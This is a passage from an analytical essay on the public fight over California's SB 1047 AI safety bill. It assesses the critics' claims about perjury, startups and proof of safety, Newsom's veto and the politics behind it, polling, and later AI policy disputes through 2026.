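His quarrel with Mowshowitz was really about that principle. Mowshowitz had accused the bill's critics of a "maximalist anti-realist reading", arguing that nobody enforces laws to the letter and that if courts did, everyone would soon be in jail. Ball had the better argument. He replied that if officials don't enforce a law as written, somebody has to choose who suffers under it, and that choice depends on politics. Companies also have to pay for the lawsuits that settle what a vague clause means, and a young company may not survive them. A bill's supporters shouldn't have to rely on the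 restraint of future prosecutors. But reading a perjury clause as written includes giving "perjury" its legal meaning, and Ball's charge then fails even if the law is strictly enforced.

a16z eventually made a narrower argument. Its August letter granted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It objected that company officers would have to swear to judgements about the size and likelihood of catastrophes, on which experts disagree. Lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the certificates would become useless. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* similarly argued that vague duties combined with perjury created "a scary situation for developers". A threat can frighten honest people even if a court would never convict them, and Brookings adds that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor.

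In August legislators removed the perjury clause and left false statements to civil law. Brookings doubts that this changed much in practice, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. Chau took the change as proof that he had been right. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* he wrote that the bill had previously meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", but no version of the bill did that. He added that it would still fine researchers enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. The bill tied its fines to the cost of training, though damages could have exceeded them, and only developers with training budgets above its thresholds could be fined.

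### Startups

The claim that SB 1047 would burden startups was strongest in the spring, because of the April text's "similar performance" test. The test permanently set the threshold at what a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could do in 2024. As researchers found cheaper ways to reach that level, the bill would have covered models built on smaller and smaller budgets.

Mowshowitz thought the clause would affect only "Mistral and Meta, not small start-ups". Ball disagreed, and he was right about that text. He pointed out that Mistral, a French AI company, was a startup less than a year old, almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees. He also noted that open models as good as GPT-3.5 were already common, and saw no reason for progress to stop there.

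The June amendments replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost threshold, which reversed the effect of falling computing prices. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer would need more than twice that much computing to come under the bill. Chau had argued that cheaper computing would let developers train larger, covered models for "the same dollar amount". After 5 June, a company that kept spending the same amount, below $100 million, would have stayed exempt indefinitely.

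a16z continued to press the point in August, with mixed success. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. Raising $100 million is not the same as spending it on one training run, but some young companies do spend on that scale, so Wiener's assurance that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was too simple. a16z also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Those three were trained from scratch, though, and the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to retraining a model that was already covered.

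The firm's broader forecast was more reasonable. The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. The Assembly committee put the leading models at about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so at that rate the largest would have crossed it in less than two years. The bill might then have covered more developers, but only those that spent more than $100 million on a model.

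Brookings says a16z misrepresented the bill when it wrote that SB 1047 applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". That is a little harsh, because on 2 August the retraining threshold had no dollar figure, so cheaper computing could have brought smaller firms under the law. The final text added the $10 million minimum. But a16z was wrong to say next that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and by then the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained or retrained a model above the thresholds.

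The legislature also addressed a16z's warning that competitors could use public records requests to obtain confidential details in a developer's safety documents. The final bill exempted those documents from disclosure.

Startups that didn't train large models could still have suffered indirectly. Many build on open-weight models because these are cheaper, and Chau predicted that the bill would leave startups fewer to choose from. a16z added that such companies might suddenly lose a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. These predictions depended on whether companies such as Meta would have stopped releasing their best models, which was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

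The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator said the bill gave them "a massive incentive" to go. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, like California's privacy laws. a16z pointed out that this wasn't in the text, and the final definition of a developer doesn't mention California. But the firm also argued both that the bill would burden commerce across the whole country and that developers could avoid it by moving, which is hard to reconcile. A court would probably have had to decide how far the law reached.

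### Proof of safety

Opponents often said developers would have to prove their models safe. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute said they would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Researchers at Caltech called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible", and Li wrote that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model".

The April text came closest to this. To claim the exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. This standard fell short of a guarantee, but it was hard to meet because researchers cannot reliably find everything a model can do. The developer also had to decide before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual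 catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

The Chamber went too far, however, in concluding that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models at all. A developer that couldn't claim the exemption could still train its model under the ordinary duties. Ball and Mowshowitz had argued over the same point. Mowshowitz saw no precautionary rule that applied before training, only a choice to certify safety early or wait until afterwards. Ball quoted the clause that listed what an uncertified developer had to do "before initiating training", including security measures and a shutdown capability. Ball was right, and under the April text, developers could not even begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical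 harm remained.

From 5 June the standard was "reasonable assurance", which the bill said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings notes that this definition was already in the text when the Caltech researchers published their letter. It was false to say at that point that the bill required proof. a16z had a better complaint, that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it did not mean.

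The August change to "reasonable care" answered that complaint. The earlier standard, reasonable assurance, required a developer to have good grounds for confidence that its model posed no unreasonable risk. Reasonable care, which courts have applied for centuries, concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty and probably less rigorous safety work, and thought the false claims about proof had helped cause the change. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz also judged that some of the August compromises weakened the bill's protections somewhat to meet objections.

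Wiener was also wrong about enforcement in July, when he assured the two firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill at that point would also have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The August amendments, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, brought the bill closer to his description by limiting fines for safety failures to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

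## Did the online campaign sway the veto, and what did it do for the movement?

The campaign against SB 1047 lost ground in August 2024, as the bill neared its final votes, when Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support and Elon Musk endorsed it. Newsom still vetoed it a month later. The evidence suggests that he listened more to donors, lobbyists and fellow Democrats than to anyone on X, although the posts helped spread one worry he shared about the bill's effect on open source.

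### Anthropic and Musk

Earlier that summer, Anthropic had asked legislators to drop the planned Frontier Model Division, every mention of perjury, a rule that large cloud providers identify their customers, and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The August amendments made most of these changes but kept the rule about cloud customers.

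Garry Tan of Y Combinator responded by warning Anthropic that its API customers were noticing "how decelerationist your policy people make you". Other companies pay to use Anthropic's models through its API (application programming interface), and startups like those Tan funds are natural customers, so his warning was a threat to Anthropic's revenue.

In From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, Brian Chau quoted the warning and endorsed it "entirely". But a viral post attacking Anthropic made him uneasy, because it reminded him of movements whose members gain status by finding new people to persecute. He therefore argued that boycotts and ostracism could fairly target whole companies such as Anthropic, legislators such as Wiener, activists such as Dan Hendrycks, and the effective-altruist funders, but should spare anonymous accounts, people with no power, and anyone trying to stay out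 of politics. He was very reluctant to target Anthropic's individual employees, who disagreed among themselves.

The threat doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Two years later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

Musk was harder to attack as a decel. On 26 August he wrote, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset", and said California should probably pass the bill. Hetzner (2024) quotes him as saying that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. He had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, so opponents could not easily attribute his support to Democratic politics.

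Some replies to Musk's endorsement focused on his business interests instead. Ari Paul, founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, told Musk that he wanted a "regulatory moat" now that he had finished his data centre, according to a report carried by Binance. Bindu Reddy, who runs the startup Abacus.AI, saw the bill as bad for Musk's business and asked why he would hurt the prospects of his own AI company, xAI. Neither had an evident tie to e/acc. Paul's theory has a gap, because a finished data centre would not have exempted xAI's next large model from the bill.

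### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom mentioned neither effective altruists nor prison in his veto message. He called the bill "well-intentioned" but objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. He said it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

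Few people on either side took Newsom's stated reasons for the veto at face value. The blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill, argued on Astral Codex Ten that nobody had wanted it to cover small models, and that opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not, which supporters gladly gave. Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had offered none of this advice while there was time to use it.

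Accelerationists could welcome the veto but not Newsom's reasoning, since his message makes more sense as a case for regulating how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Dean Ball read it this way in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto. He called Newsom wise but found the reasoning alarming, because rules on uses could require businesses to file paperwork for every new thing they did with a computer. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session, by his own count, and said he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve."

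Newsom may also have had reasons he did not give. Alexander's account of the politics comes from anonymous people who had worked to pass the bill, so it favours their side. They pointed to Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor who gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against his 2021 recall and helped organise the technology industry's support for him. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and the governor owed him favours. Alexander thought something similar was probably true of Tan and of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn.

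Andreessen Horowitz could also reach Newsom privately. It hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to him, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Transformer, which also favoured the bill, reports that Google lobbied hard and was a major donor to three of the House Democrats who opposed the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. A donation does not show why a politician took a position, and Conway held a stake in Anthropic, which backed the bill. Still, Newsom was widely thought to want the presidency, and he would need these people's help.

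Pelosi's opposition made a veto easier for Newsom to defend within his own party. Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress as Wiener did in the state senate, called the bill "ill informed". Alexander passed on a rumour that she wanted to stop Wiener from taking her seat when she retired. She endorsed his opponent in 2026, which fits the rumour but doesn't show that rivalry was why she opposed the bill two years earlier.

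The best-documented link between the public argument and the governor is Fei-Fei Li, who wrote in Fortune that the shutdown duty would devastate open source. The House Democrats' letter and Pelosi's statement relied on her article, according to an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. On the day of the veto, Newsom named her as an adviser on what to do next. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, which neither the article nor the politicians disclosed. But she was a prominent scientist with her own views, and Andrew Ng, a scientist of similar standing, was making much the same case.

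At a conference in mid-September, Newsom spoke of the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Many people had raised this objection on X since April, and experts raised it there too. In July, for example, Yann LeCun shared an argument of Ng's on X and added that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI". The campaign may well have helped make this the standard objection, but there is no sign that Newsom got it from X. He could have heard it from Li, members of Congress or lobbyists.

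Alexander's sources reached a similar judgement about Andreessen Horowitz. They thought that its campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but that the firm was one of several major opponents and "maybe not the one with the most political clout". Having lost, they had reason to blame cronyism rather than their own failure to persuade. But they also detested Andreessen Horowitz, which they accused of dishonesty, so they had no motive to play down its part.

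The opponents also did not win by outnumbering the bill's supporters. More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September, and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal from the bill's supporters.

### The polls

The campaign did not win over the public either, though the first polls were unreliable because each side wrote its own questions. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, publicised a poll showing 82 percent support for the bill's "core provisions". People answering such a question learn what a law is meant to achieve but little about its drawbacks. Opponents released a poll whose wording Alexander parodied as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION".

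The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had found 59 percent in favour of the bill and 20 percent against. It then wrote a new question with Ball, an opponent of the bill, that presented the arguments for and against in random order. This time 62 percent were in favour and 25 percent against, with strong support among both Republicans and Democrats. The margin fell only from 39 points to 37, so the earlier wording had not distorted the result much.

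Most of these people had probably never thought about the bill before a pollster described it to them. That made a veto fairly safe, because voters who agreed with Wiener were unlikely to punish Newsom over it. A donor who opposed the bill would have remembered if he had signed it.

### Celebration

Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Tim Sweeney joked about "Sant/acc Claus", a play on the movement's "/acc" suffix, and opponents held an "SB 1047 Veto Party". They joked about the veto as a win for acceleration, although Newsom had just promised more regulation.

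Pelosi praised Newsom for letting "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech" dominate, which was close to Andreessen Horowitz's language about Little Tech. But Google and OpenAI also thanked him the same day, which fits poorly with the idea that the veto favored small players over big tech.

Alexander proposed using share prices to test whether the veto had spared California a disaster. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. Afterward, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, no more than the Nasdaq index. If investors had expected the law to destroy 30 percent of these companies' value, removing a one-in-three risk of it should have raised their shares by about 11 percent. The small rise is evidence against predictions that the law would ruin the industry. But the test can't distinguish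 an expected loss of 1 or 2 percent from ordinary daily price changes, and it provides little evidence about startups that relied on free open-weight models.

### Did SB 1047 push the tech right toward Trump?

By the end of 2024, accelerationists could claim the veto of SB 1047 as a victory and had allies about to enter the White House, but the two developments were largely unrelated.

Andreessen Horowitz published its "Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. The firm argued that bad policy had become a leading threat to startups and promised to back politicians of either party who would help them. Later that month, Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz explained on their podcast why they were supporting Trump. They complained about federal regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency companies, antitrust officials who obstructed startup sales to larger firms,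 and Biden's executive order on AI. Andreessen called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains the final straw. The tax would have applied to very rich people's gains on shares they had not sold, which make up most of a venture capitalist's wealth.

All of these were federal matters, and a president could do something about each of them. Trump had no power over a bill in Sacramento. Andreessen did say after the election that AI policy had helped decide him, but he meant meetings with Biden's officials in May 2024. The firm's political money tells the same story, since tens of millions of dollars of it went to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

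Musk is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the fight over SB 1047 drove tech figures to Trump, because he endorsed Trump and later supported the bill. The bill's fate also gave people little reason to abandon the Democrats, since a Democrat wrote it but other Democrats led the opposition and a Democratic governor vetoed it. The fight may have deepened Andreessen's distrust of the party on AI, but he would very likely have endorsed Trump without it.

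The election then gave the bill's opponents far more influence than the veto had. Trump made the investor David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar". Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI.

### The capture argument in power

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large AI companies to report on safety. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse the bill and that OpenAI lobbied against it. Two weeks after the signing, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He said the company was stirring up fear to get laws that would bury startups in paperwork.

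The official in charge of federal AI policy was now using almost the same words about Anthropic that Chau had used in an August 2024 newsletter. Zeff doubted the charge, because a company with a truly sophisticated strategy would be unlikely to make an enemy of the federal government.

The funding of AI safety groups became an issue again the same week. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to Encode, formerly Encode Justice, and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said their opposition to OpenAI's restructuring raised questions about "who was funding them". The company also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. Through a lawsuit, OpenAI could demand documents about the kind of links that critics on X could only speculate about in 2024.

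Opponents of state AI laws had also begun raising money for elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million pledged. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

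Wiener also ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress. *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026) reported that his opponent, Connie Chan, conceded on 4 November 2026 with Wiener ahead 55.5 percent to 44.5. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Voters had many reasons to choose between them, so the result is not a referendum on AI, but it shows that three years of writing AI safety bills had not ended Wiener's career in the city with the most to lose from them.

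By then the argument had moved to Washington. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, introduced Amodei as "the effective altruist". Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic". According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), he also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the alarm, was "orchestrated".

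As an alternative, Sacks told the labs to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The final version of SB 1047 was similar in that it required no approval and tied most of its fines to actual or imminent harm. It differed mainly in requiring safety plans and audits beforehand.

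In October, Sacks attacked what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill" then circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but objected that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher and added a minimum cost of $100 million. If the new draft has no such minimum, his complaint is better founded than most startups' complaints about the final text of SB 1047.

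On 30 November, Amodei published a fuller plan that included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting.

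The charge is better supported than it was in 2024, when most of the largest companies fought the bill. In 2026 the leading labs were asking for rules. Karpf, who wants AI regulated, also thought Amodei's commercial position was a reason not to let him set the terms. However, Sacks's point about fixed costs holds only if the rules apply to small developers, and a law could exempt them, as SB 1047 tried to do. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That is a fair safety objection to an exemption, but it also gives startups a reason to doubt that one would last.

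### Who changed sides

OpenAI's position changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, but on the day Amodei's plan came out, Sam Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and a requirement that labs prove their safeguards before going further. A year earlier, Brockman had helped fund the super PAC opposing state AI laws.

Ball's position changed less than it might seem. The day after the veto, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules for the largest labs. He called safety advocates "a long-term friend" of technological progress and urged them not to join forces with people who simply disliked AI. In 2025, after a few months as an adviser in Trump's White House, he credited the drafters of SB 53, a bill much like what he had asked for, with restraint and respect for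 technical reality.

Verdon has not changed his position. In December 2024, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) featured him in connection with whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", analogous to the constitutional right to own guns. On the podcast *The Last Invention*, he described the choice as "accelerate or die". Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview released in July 2026, has that slogan as one chapter title and "Doomers Power Centralization" as another.
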